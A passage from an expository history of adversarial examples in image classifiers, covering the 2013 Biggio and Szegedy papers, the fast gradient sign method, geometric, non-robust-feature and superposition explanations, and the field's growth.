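The September paper also includes a demonstration with images, which matters most for the comparison with the December paper. Biggio and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 MNIST images to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7, then altered a 3 until the classifier took it for a 7. They limited the sum of all the pixel changes to 5,000 grey levels, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. Each of the 500 steps used ten of those levels.

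The altered digit looked only slightly like a 7. The summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes it as obviously a 3 to a human observer. With strong mimicry, the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, which a person might reasonably find ambiguous. Biggio and colleagues didn't claim that the changes were hard to see, and they didn't test whether people noticed them.

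The limit alone does not determine how visible the changes are. A total of 5,000 levels spread evenly over all 784 pixels is about 6 per pixel, a distortion of 0.025, which would be faint. The same total could turn about 20 pixels from black to white, a distortion of 0.16, which anyone would see. The digits that Szegedy and colleagues altered had distortions of about 0.06, and those changes were also visible. On digits, the two groups' changes may not have differed much in visibility, and the stronger claim made in December rests on the photographs.

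The digit attack in the September paper targeted a linear SVM, according to both that paper and *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library that reproduces the demonstration. Biggio and Roli later wrote that the September paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers, but its attacks on nonlinear classifiers all involved PDF files. It therefore showed that gradient attacks defeat neural networks and that they work on images, but not that they defeat neural networks on images.

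### Who found it first?

Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the study of adversarial attacks to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their work at a conference. They trace the field to 2004, and point to a workshop on the subject at a major machine-learning conference in 2007, a special issue of the journal Machine Learning, and an annual workshop on AI and security that held its tenth meeting in 2017. In their view, deep learning researchers independently rediscovered things that security researchers already knew, such as attacks through surrogate models, repeated gradient steps within a fixed limit, and retraining on attacks.

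There is a strong case that earlier work anticipated the methods. The September paper clearly describes the first two, and the work on spam had introduced a form of the third in 2004. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) agrees that the paper by Biggio and colleagues came out first and calls the two discoveries concurrent. Biggio and Roli also describe a parallel discovery and thank Goodfellow for comments on their timeline. The two sides disagree more about how much credit the earlier field deserves than about the dates.

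Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with observing transfer first, while Biggio and Roli claim the first experiment for the September paper. Judging by the published papers, Biggio and Roli are right about transfer between classifiers of the same type trained on different data. But Szegedy and colleagues also found that their examples fooled classifiers of other types and sizes. They treated the shared errors as a fact about what networks learn, not as a way to attack a classifier through a surrogate.

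Szegedy probably saw the effect first, although Biggio and colleagues were the first to publish a gradient attack. Szegedy dates his first examples to 2011, and Goodfellow's earliest written record of that work is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural-network researcher in Montreal. Biggio and Roli say that their gradient attack was a response to the PDF paper of February 2013, though they could have known about that paper some months earlier, since two of their co-authors had written it.

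| | Biggio and colleagues, September 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To test security against evasion | To examine the stability of networks |
| Search | Lowest score within a limit on the change | Smallest change that gives a wrong label |
| Neural networks attacked | One hidden layer, with keyword counts as input | Up to eight layers, with digits and photographs as input |
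| Images altered | A 3 taken for a 7 by a linear SVM | Digits, cars and varied photographs |
| Transfer | To the same type of classifier trained on other files | Also between different types and sizes of classifier |

Four things were new in December. The changes to photographs were hardly visible. The inputs included natural images, not only digits or lists of keywords. The networks included AlexNet, one of the best of the time. Szegedy and colleagues also showed that adversarial examples transferred between neural networks trained to recognize digits on separate halves of the training set. The September experiment with surrogates partly anticipated this last result, but the other three have no real precedent in the security work.

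### Testing the explanations for the gap

Security researchers had known since 2004 that a few well-chosen changes could defeat a linear classifier, and they had used digits as test cases since 2006. But nobody in the field had published a faintly altered photograph that a good classifier got wrong. Several explanations are possible, but none is sufficient by itself.

The explanation that best fits Biggio and Roli's history is that researchers trusted nonlinear classifiers to resist attack. They say the idea that such classifiers were harder to evade was becoming popular, and the February paper shows that experienced researchers took it seriously. This trust probably delayed attacks on neural networks. But it cannot explain why nobody reported that faint changes to images could fool a classifier, because linear image classifiers have the same weakness, as the December results for digits confirmed.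 Researchers could have found this weakness years earlier by applying the known attack on linear filters to pixel values and looking for the smallest successful change.

The kind of data earlier researchers worked with helps explain why they did not anticipate the finding. A spammer can only add a whole word or leave it out, whereas pixel values can shift by tiny amounts, and thousands of these shifts can add up to a large change in the classifier's score. "Imperceptible" also has no clear meaning for a malicious PDF file, because readers don't see an extra keyword in the file's structure and the attacker cares only whether the malicious code still runs. A spam message must remain readable, but the added words can be obvious. Researchers working on either problem would not have thought to ask whether a person could tell the original from the altered version.

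Earlier work on data such as PDF files may also have influenced how Biggio and colleagues designed their experiment with digits. They measured changes to both by the sum of the absolute changes, which for a PDF file is the number of added keywords. Biggio and Roli note that limiting this sum produces strong changes in a few pixels, like grains of salt and pepper, while limiting the length of the perturbation or the largest change produces a faint blur. With a different measure, the digit experiment might have produced much fainter changes.

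Security researchers also studied attacks that used images. From 2005, spammers put their messages inside images, and when filters began to read the text in those images, the spammers covered it with noise. The altered images often fooled the software, but people could still read them. Biggio and Roli took part in research on these images. But the noise was easy to see and did not follow the gradient of any classifier, so the failures looked like ordinary trouble reading poor images.

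Security researchers described their results in terms of how much effort an attack takes, rather than what a classifier has learned. This focus explains how they interpreted small changes better than why they failed to find them in images. If five keywords get a file past a detector, a security engineer concludes that the detector is easy to beat. The same observation could have raised doubts about whether the detector recognises malicious files at all, and Biggio and colleagues did ask whether the logical structure of a PDF file is enough to identify malware. But an interest in effort doesn't steer researchers away from small changes. Lowd and Meek looked for the evasion that took the least effort, which is usually a small change.

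Another reason, according to Goodfellow, is that adversarial examples did not interest most researchers before about 2013 "because mistakes were the rule, not the exception". This is convincing for photographs, since even the best programs still got many ordinary ones wrong, but much less so for digits, which classifiers had read with few errors for years before AlexNet. The small networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked on MNIST did not depend on the advances of 2012. The detectors in security research were also highly accurate on ordinary files. And if Szegedy's own date is right, he found the effect a year before AlexNet. The weakness of early image classifiers probably explains why few people would have cared about the finding, but not why nobody made it earlier.

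The two fields also had little contact. None of the 13 works that Szegedy and colleagues cite is about evasion or classifier security. Biggio and colleagues cite 26 works, none about the deep networks that had just transformed image recognition. For the digits, they cite a 1995 comparison of methods. The two groups described closely related attacks within three months of each other without citing each other's work.

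Citations are imperfect evidence of what people had read, and the two fields were never completely separate. Globerson and Roweis presented their paper at one of the main machine-learning conferences, and the 2007 workshop took place at another. The separation can explain why deep learning researchers reinvented existing methods. It explains the lack of earlier adversarial photographs only in combination with the other reasons, because security researchers who knew the attack had little reason to try it on AlexNet, and the image researchers working with AlexNet seldom had cause to think about attackers.

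Of these explanations, the kind of data seems the most important for security researchers. It explains how they chose to measure changes, why they weren't interested in whether the changes were visible, and why their one published gradient attack on an image was a side demonstration. Trust in nonlinearity affected only part of the field and disappeared soon after someone tested it. The accuracy of image classifiers helps explain the finding's reception more than its timing.

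### The people who were already changing pixels

None of this explains why researchers who studied the insides of networks did not report the effect. They could compute the gradient, they worked with images, and they wanted to know what networks had learned. Biggio and colleagues even say that similar work inspired their gradient attack, citing a 2002 technique that Polina Golland developed to show which changes to an input would move it from one class towards another.

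Erhan and colleagues and Simonyan and colleagues missed adversarial examples partly because they started activation maximization from random pixels or a blank image. Nothing kept the result close to a real photograph, so an unclear picture looked like a limitation of the method or a sign that the unit responded to several things. Neither group had a correctly labelled original to compare it with, so they would not have noticed that a tiny change was enough to alter the label.

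Simonyan and colleagues computed the input gradient for real photographs to make their saliency maps. Moving a photograph one step along that gradient and checking the label might have revealed the problem. They had little reason to change the photographs, because they were trying to locate the object in the picture and the maps already did that. Zeiler and Fergus changed photographs and checked the label, but they used grey squares, shifts and rotations that anyone could see.

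The search that revealed adversarial examples combined three choices: starting from an image the network classified correctly, changing it in whatever way raised another label's score, and comparing the result with the original. Each choice was familiar by 2011, but only someone who wanted to see one object turn into another had an obvious reason to make all three. According to Goodfellow, this was Szegedy's aim.

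Other researchers may have found adversarial examples without publishing them. Szegedy says he left his own unpublished for more than a year. Others might have seen the label change on a picture that looked the same, suspected a bug and moved on.

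## What the errors say about learned features

Researchers still disagree about why a faint change to a photograph of a bus can make a network answer "ostrich". Four explanations have shaped the debate since 2014. The proposed causes are the way networks add up their inputs, the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, predictive patterns that people cannot see, and features that share units inside the network. Each explanation has good evidence in some setting, but none explains all the errors. The last one also suggests a connection between the two halves of the 2013 paper, which Szegedy and colleagues left unconnected.

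### Many tiny changes, one large shift

Early in the debate, researchers commonly thought of deep networks as highly non-linear, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), and extreme non-linearity seemed a natural cause of such erratic answers. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks fail because they behave too much like linear classifiers.

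If a linear classifier gives pixel i the weight wᵢ, a perturbation η changes its score by the sum of all the products wᵢηᵢ. Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. The most that one pixel can add to the score is ε|wᵢ|, which happens when the pixel goes up by ε if its weight is positive and down by ε if its weight is negative. If every pixel changes in this way, the score rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

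where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 input values. Let ε be 1/255, a single brightness level, and let m be 0.01. The score then shifts by 0.01 × 150,528/255, or about 5.9. If "dog" and "cat" were equally likely before and the difference between their scores changes by this amount, the odds become about 365 to 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, they typically shift the score by only εm√n, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller. This is a simple explanation of why random noise did so little damage in the 2013 experiments.

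Goodfellow and colleagues added that a good classifier should ignore changes this small. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels and discards finer detail, so a difference smaller than one level carries no information about the object.

Image size alone doesn't make a classifier more vulnerable, although the formula seems to imply that it does. If someone enlarges a picture by replacing each pixel with four identical ones and divides every weight by four, the classifier's scores and the sum of its absolute weights stay the same, so the attack is no more effective. Vulnerability depends on how large that sum is relative to the usual gap between scores, and the linear argument doesn't explain why training should make this ratio large.

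### The fast gradient sign method

For a deep network, the same reasoning holds approximately near a given image. If g is the input gradient of the loss, a small perturbation η changes the loss by about the sum of the products gᵢηᵢ. The best choice within the limit ε is therefore

η = ε sign(g),

where sign(g) replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one backward pass through the network, whereas the 2013 attack ran a long search for every image.

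The three-pixel classifier from earlier, with a "dog" score of 2p₁ − p₂ + 0.5p₃, shows how the two attacks differ. The image (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) scored 0.35. With ε = 0.1, the new method changes the pixels by (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, exactly to the boundary. The shortest perturbation, about (−0.13, +0.07, −0.03), is smaller overall but changes the first pixel by more than 0.1.

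The method's best-known result involves a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues report that GoogLeNet, a successor to AlexNet, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After a change of 0.007 per pixel value, which corresponds to the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the network labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. It labelled the pattern of changes alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with only 8.2 per cent confidence.

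On MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered test digits. A maxout network, in which each unit passes on the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. However, a change of 0.25 per pixel is visible, and it is about four times the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues had needed. Goodfellow and colleagues defended a change of this size because MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them. These figures show that the attack is reliable and takes little compute, but the panda image is better evidence that it works with changes nobody would notice.

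### Does linearity explain shared mistakes?

Two results support the linear account. A method that uses only the slope at one point succeeds, and when Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along an adversarial direction, its scores followed almost straight lines. They also tested a much less linear classifier, a network of RBF units, which respond only to inputs close to a learned point. It misclassified 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on ordinary digits. However, the network generalised poorly, and attempts to train deeper networks of this kind went badly.

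On photographs, the linear approximation seems to break down sooner. The 2018 survey cites an ImageNet experiment in which the method caused error rates of 63 to 69 per cent for values of ε from 2 to 32 brightness levels. A sixteenfold increase in ε therefore had little effect on the error rate. If the network were close to linear over that range, the larger steps should have caused many more errors.

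Transfer is harder to explain, especially because classifiers fooled by the same altered digit often agree on the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble a linear classifier trained on that task. To test this, they altered digits to fool the maxout network and then ran the softmax classifier and the RBF network on them. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. When the maxout network and the RBF network were both wrong, they did so 54.3 per cent of the time.

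The difference fits the hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues, but 54.3 per cent is still far more agreement than chance would produce with nine possible wrong labels. They attributed it to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, because that network also agreed with the softmax classifier about half the time. But some digits also resemble each other, and a damaged 4 may look more like a 9 than a 0 to almost any classifier, linear or not. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the mistakes that transfer. The hypothesis explains how small changes add up once a network has its weights, but the particular weights, and therefore the particular errors, must depend on the data and the training.

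### Errors that cannot be far away

The errors may arise even without a flaw in the network. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proposed that in a space with many dimensions, almost every correctly classified point must lie close to an error, even if errors make up a very small share of the space.

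Gilmer and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with an exact right answer. A network had to decide which of two spheres a point was on, where the spheres had the same centre in 500 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million new ones and saw no errors. They then searched for errors by following the gradient, rescaling the point after every step to keep it on its own sphere so that its true label could not change. The nearest error they found to a random point on the inner sphere was on average only 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

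This is possible because of how points spread over a sphere. If we call any one direction north, a random point in n dimensions typically lies about 1/√n above or below the equator, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly all points are therefore close to the equator. Errors would be farthest from other points if they were all in a cap around the north pole. But a cap that contains 1 per cent of all points must reach down to a height of about 0.10, so a typical point near the equator is only about 0.10 from an error.

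Gilmer and colleagues proved that no arrangement of errors does better. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a normal distribution lies below. For 99 per cent accuracy, this gives 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. For one error in ten million, it gives 5.2/22.4, or 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer thus only about doubles the distance. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the measured distances were close to this limit. On the spheres, errors can therefore be very rare yet close to almost every point, much as the 2013 paper had conjectured for images.

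### From spheres to photographs

It is doubtful whether this result carries over to natural images. The theorem assumes that points are spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are not spread evenly over the space of possible images. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends this kind of argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and its limits hold whatever the shape of the boundary between classes. But it still assumes that each class takes up enough space. If pictures of dogs fill only a tiny, oddly shaped part of the space of possible images, that assumption may fail.

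A limit that applies to every classifier should also apply to people. People mislabel some photographs, so if photographs were spread like points on a sphere, almost every photograph would have a near-copy that a person would mislabel. Researchers can't search for these near-copies by running backpropagation on a person, as they can with a network. Still, perturbations that make networks misclassify images usually don't change people's answers, which suggests that people's errors are arranged differently or that the theorem's conditions don't hold.

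Errors were avoidable even on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 adjustable coefficients. It learned a perfect boundary when given an unlimited supply of training points. When trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its coefficients were outside the range a perfect boundary requires. The errors in these coefficients cancelled out on most points. When the researchers started from a perfect boundary and continued ordinary training, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps, because training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss.

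The ellipsoid shows how a classifier can be almost always right for reasons that fail under attack, and the same may be true of image classifiers. The geometric limit does not explain transfer, however, because it requires only that each classifier have errors nearby, and two classifiers' errors could lie in completely different directions.

### Patterns that people do not see

Transfer makes more sense if different networks learn the same patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that ordinary images contain many patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using these patterns.

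They define a feature f very broadly, as any function that turns an image x into a number. With two classes and a label y of +1 or −1,

- f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label;
- f is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for every image;
- f is a useful, non-robust feature if it meets the first condition but not the second.

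Suppose a faint texture measures +0.01 on average in pictures of dogs and −0.01 in pictures of cats, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each class. Its sign gives the right label about 98 per cent of the time, but a change of 0.02 reverses it. Ear shape might average +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The same change hardly affects this measurement, but its sign is right only 84 per cent of the time, so training for accuracy would favour the texture.

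Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such patterns:

1. Take a training image, for example of a cat, and choose another label, such as "dog".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary trained network answer "dog". To a person, the picture still shows a cat.
3. Store the picture with the label "dog", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures.
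5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered test images with their true labels.

A person would see the new training set as mislabelled throughout. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second would learn nothing from them that helped it classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. They chose the new labels at random in one variant and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every cat a "dog".

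| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because, when the labels follow a fixed rule, a network that learned visible shapes would call every real cat a "dog" and get nearly everything wrong. Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 per cent accuracy, so 43.7 per cent means the network learned a good deal from the perturbations even though the visible content pointed to the wrong answer.

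A second experiment, by Ilyas and colleagues, shows that linearity cannot be the whole cause of vulnerability. They built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. For each original image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until its last-layer activations in that network matched the original's. Networks trained in the ordinary way on these images became considerably harder to fool. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifiers were accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks. Vulnerability can therefore change with the data even when the units and the training method stay the same.

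### Replies to the non-robust account

In a discussion of the paper published by the online journal Distill in 2019, Gabriel Goh suggested that some visible information could leak into the relabelled images, because a perturbation that pushes a cat towards "dog" may also make it very slightly more dog-like in ways a person would recognise. Ilyas and colleagues report that he found this leakage could produce a small amount of test accuracy when the labels were random. It cannot easily explain the accuracy when the labels followed a fixed rule, because visible features then count against the right answer.

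Goh also found a gap in the definitions. They allow a single feature to be the sum of a useful, robust pattern and a useless, fragile one. This feature would predict the label, and an attacker could reverse it, but all its predictive value would come from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definitions allow this, but replied that such features could not produce their results, because the perturbations would contain only the useless part, and a network trained on them would fail on ordinary images.

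Preetum Nakkiran showed that other kinds of adversarial example exist. He made perturbations that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify well. Those errors seem to be quirks of a single network, so the phrase "not bugs" in the title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper goes too far. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that non-robust features need not be the only cause. But they took his result as support for their view of transfer, because the perturbations that didn't transfer also contained nothing useful for a new network to learn.

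Their own test of transfer also supports this. They trained five network designs on images altered to fool a standard ResNet-50 network and relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is only a correlation across five designs, but shared patterns in the data would also explain why, in 2013, digits altered to fool one network fooled another trained on entirely different digits.

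Whether the patterns are real features of objects remains open to dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) accepts that they are useful for ordinary classification and examines whether they remain useful under other ways of training. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers whether they might be artifacts of how machines process images. It also cites experiments in which people guessed the machine's label for adversarial images at rates well above chance, so at least some of the patterns may be partly visible to people.

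If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the faint changes that Szegedy got instead of wings or a blue sky may have been features the network used.

### When features share units

The non-robust account locates the problem in the data and leaves open how a network stores what it learns. Superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has units, offers a possible answer. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ in a layer. Reading off feature j gives

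aⱼ + Σ aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩,

where the sum covers all the other features. It is zero if their directions are at right angles to vⱼ. If they overlap, it adds interference.

On ordinary images, few features are present at once, so the interference stays small and the network can subtract a constant to suppress it. If a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, one of those others at its full strength of 1 adds only 0.1 of interference. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although the original feature has not changed. This extends the linear argument from pixels to features and adds that the overlaps determine which small changes add up.

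Elhage and colleagues found this effect in the very small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They limited perturbations to a tenth of the average input's length and calculated the most harmful ones directly. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, closely following the number of features stored per unit. They were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability in real networks superposition caused, and noted that other convincing theories did not involve it.

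### Testing superposition as the cause

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and suggested that superposition might be the main cause. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them, making the features rarer from one network to the next to increase superposition. Under attacks like those of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability and features per unit correlated at about 0.99. Both quantities rise as features become rarer, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. More convincingly, training the toy networks on attacked inputs made them more robust and also reduced the number of features they stored per unit. Causation therefore seems to run in both directions.

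One exception suggests that vulnerability depends on more than the amount of superposition. It dipped when the networks stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. In such a pair, raising one feature pushes the other below zero, where the max(0, x) step removes the effect.

For evidence from a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that others had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. But a robust network may discard fine detail, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct whether or not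 features overlapped.

They also counted active features. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 on average, and images altered by an attack with many small gradient steps activated 351. Images altered with the fast gradient sign method activated 128, almost the same as ordinary ones. That attack also fools networks, so a surge of interfering features cannot be necessary for an error. (In September 2025, the authors corrected a plotting mistake that had exaggerated the difference between clean and adversarial images.)

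Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, examined which perturbations succeed. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer units than classes. Because the researchers knew the labeling rule, they could recalculate the correct label after each perturbation and count only the perturbations that fooled the network without changing the correct label.

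They derived the most effective perturbation from the directions the network had assigned to the classes, then compared it with the perturbations a gradient attack found. The cosine between the two was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations scored about zero. This match alone is weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. In a linear network, the best perturbation is the input gradient of the difference between two scores, so a good gradient attack should find it whether or not features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula for the perturbation doesn't establish superposition as the source of vulnerability.

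The controls are much stronger evidence. When the network had as many units as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With a fixed number of units, adding classes made the network steadily easier to fool. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

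The same study offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the pieces of evidence were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the researchers linked the evidence for pairs of classes, the rate rose to 33 per cent. A pattern linking all the classes led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. Shared data can therefore produce the same interference in different networks, which the linear account assumed but did not explain.

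### Beyond toy networks

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, they measured how well the overlap between the labels' directions predicted an attack's effect on the scores of labels other than the original and the target. For instance, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units for the ten labels, but fell to 0.16 when it had ten units.

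But Shi and colleagues report that the wider networks were still vulnerable, with resistance to attack staying low and roughly flat as the width of the layer changed. Giving each label its own unit removed most of the predicted pattern but not the vulnerability. The measurements cover only the directions for the labels, so features may still overlap in earlier layers, or the remaining errors may have another cause. Stevinson and colleagues themselves claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

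The linear classifiers of 2013 were also vulnerable to adversarial examples, even though they had no hidden layer in which features could share units, so such sharing isn't necessary for the vulnerability.

Later work suggests that robustness and superposition don't always move in opposite directions. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network represents. They found that with training against attacks, this number could increase when the task was simple for the size of the network, and fell when the task was hard. If overlap between features were the main weakness, such training should always reduce it.

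Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine superposition with non-robust features. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with strengths of 6.0 and 0.2, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Training on attacked inputs made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity he tested, while ordinary training kept every feature at two of the levels. This shows how robust training could reduce superposition by discarding fragile features, but the design makes the result almost certain. The attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, which is about 1 or more, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. The attack could therefore create or erase any weak feature, and the network lost very little by ignoring them.

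*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), which studies language models, leaves open whether forcing features closer to right angles would also make networks harder to attack. Testing this on a large image classifier would be more informative than finding another correlation, because nobody has yet been able to change superposition alone in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. Shi and colleagues similarly concluded in September 2026 that controlled examples link shared directions to adversarial vulnerability, but that it remains unclear how common the mechanism is in deep networks.

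### The two halves of the 2013 paper

Superposition could help explain both properties that Szegedy and colleagues reported. When features share units, some units respond to several unrelated things, and an attacker can combine many small changes by exploiting the overlaps between features. Gorton and Lewis therefore suggest that research on interpretability and research on robustness may have the same goal.

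Mixed units are only weak evidence of the overlap between features that an attacker needs, because a network's vulnerability does not depend on whether its features line up with single units. Stevinson and colleagues proved that rotating all the directions in a layer together leaves the best attack unchanged in their linear setting. The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* had already shown that such a change can make units much less meaningful to people without changing the network's answers. A layer could therefore have mixed units and no interference if its features were at right angles to one another but not lined up with the units.

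Non-robust features provide a second link, which concerns the method of the first half rather than its conclusion. Someone who looks at the images that most activate a unit can name only what people can see, such as white flowers. The images look just as convincing if the unit also responds to a faint pattern that happens to occur in photographs of flowers. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to a network as long as the network relies on such patterns. This would apply equally to units, random directions and the features sparse autoencoders find.

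## How a side result became a research field

The vaguely titled "Intriguing properties of neural networks" devoted half its length to the perturbations, which Szegedy had set aside for a year or more. This result started a field that now produces several papers a day. Many surprising results attract only a few follow-up studies, but work on this one kept growing, largely because the experiments needed few resources and researchers agreed on a score that any new defence could claim to improve.

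### Counting the papers

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who spent much of this period at Google, kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples. In a reading guide for newcomers, last updated in November 2019, he linked to the list and put the total at more than 1,000 (Carlini, 2018). The list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda now continues it with a program trained on Carlini's choices. Waseda lists 2,806 papers from mid-September 2025 to the start of September 2026, or about eight a day.

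These totals overstate the growth of research on altered images. The program includes any paper it rates at least 40 per cent likely to belong, and its entries for August 2026 include many about chatbots and tampered training data. Machine-learning research as a whole also expanded in these years. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) filtered 612,495 preprints from the previous ten years and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, which suggests the field's share was roughly one in sixty.

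*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers cited in review articles on AI security, and both numbers stayed low until about 2015. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers from about 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. Whether the field neglected defence depends on which papers are counted, however, because the balance was different at leading conferences. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) found more than 400 papers on the subject at six leading conferences over three years. About 74 per cent of those at machine-learning conferences dealt with defences, compared with 40 per cent at computer vision conferences.

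In 2024, the machine-learning conference ICLR gave its first Test of Time award, for papers from its 2013 and 2014 meetings. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" was runner-up to a paper on variational autoencoders, a type of generative model. ICLR said the runner-up's work on barely visible changes had "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks" and the matching work on defences. ICLR did not mention the paper's study of single units.

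### Cheap attacks and memorable pictures

The fast gradient sign method of 2014 needed only one gradient. In a 2016 lecture, Goodfellow called it a "cheap, closed form attack", meaning that a formula gives the perturbation directly. A student with a trained network could now alter a whole test set in little more time than the network needs to classify it a few times. This speed also helped defenders, who could make new adversarial examples at every step of training.

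Shared software made the research even easier. In his lecture, Goodfellow promoted CleverHans, an open-source library named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. The library provided standard versions of the attacks, so groups could compare results without writing their own code. Google later published a self-study course with 24 simplified defences for students to break. *AutoAdvExBench* likens these exercises to "capture the flag" contests, in which security students compete to break into practice systems.

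The number of papers began to climb soon after the fast attack appeared, and the small amount of computation it needed may have contributed. But deep learning was also spreading at the time, and other kinds of attack arrived in 2016, so the dates alone aren't enough to tell how much.

The results were also easy to show to an audience. The slides for Carlini's talk *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning* (2018) begin with pictures of dogs and a network's labels for them, such as "French Bulldog" with 95 per cent confidence and "Great Dane" with 67 per cent. The next label is "guacamole", with 99.99 per cent confidence. Carlini's first lesson is "Don't classify dogs with neural networks", which he extends to all images after showing a picture that the network labels a school bus. He then turns to speech, with a recording that Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribed as the opening of *A Tale of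 Two Cities*.

People can see that something has gone wrong in pictures of adversarial examples without knowing what a gradient is. However, it is hard to say how many researchers these pictures drew in, and they don't show how often an attack succeeds.

### Attacks on models that nobody could inspect

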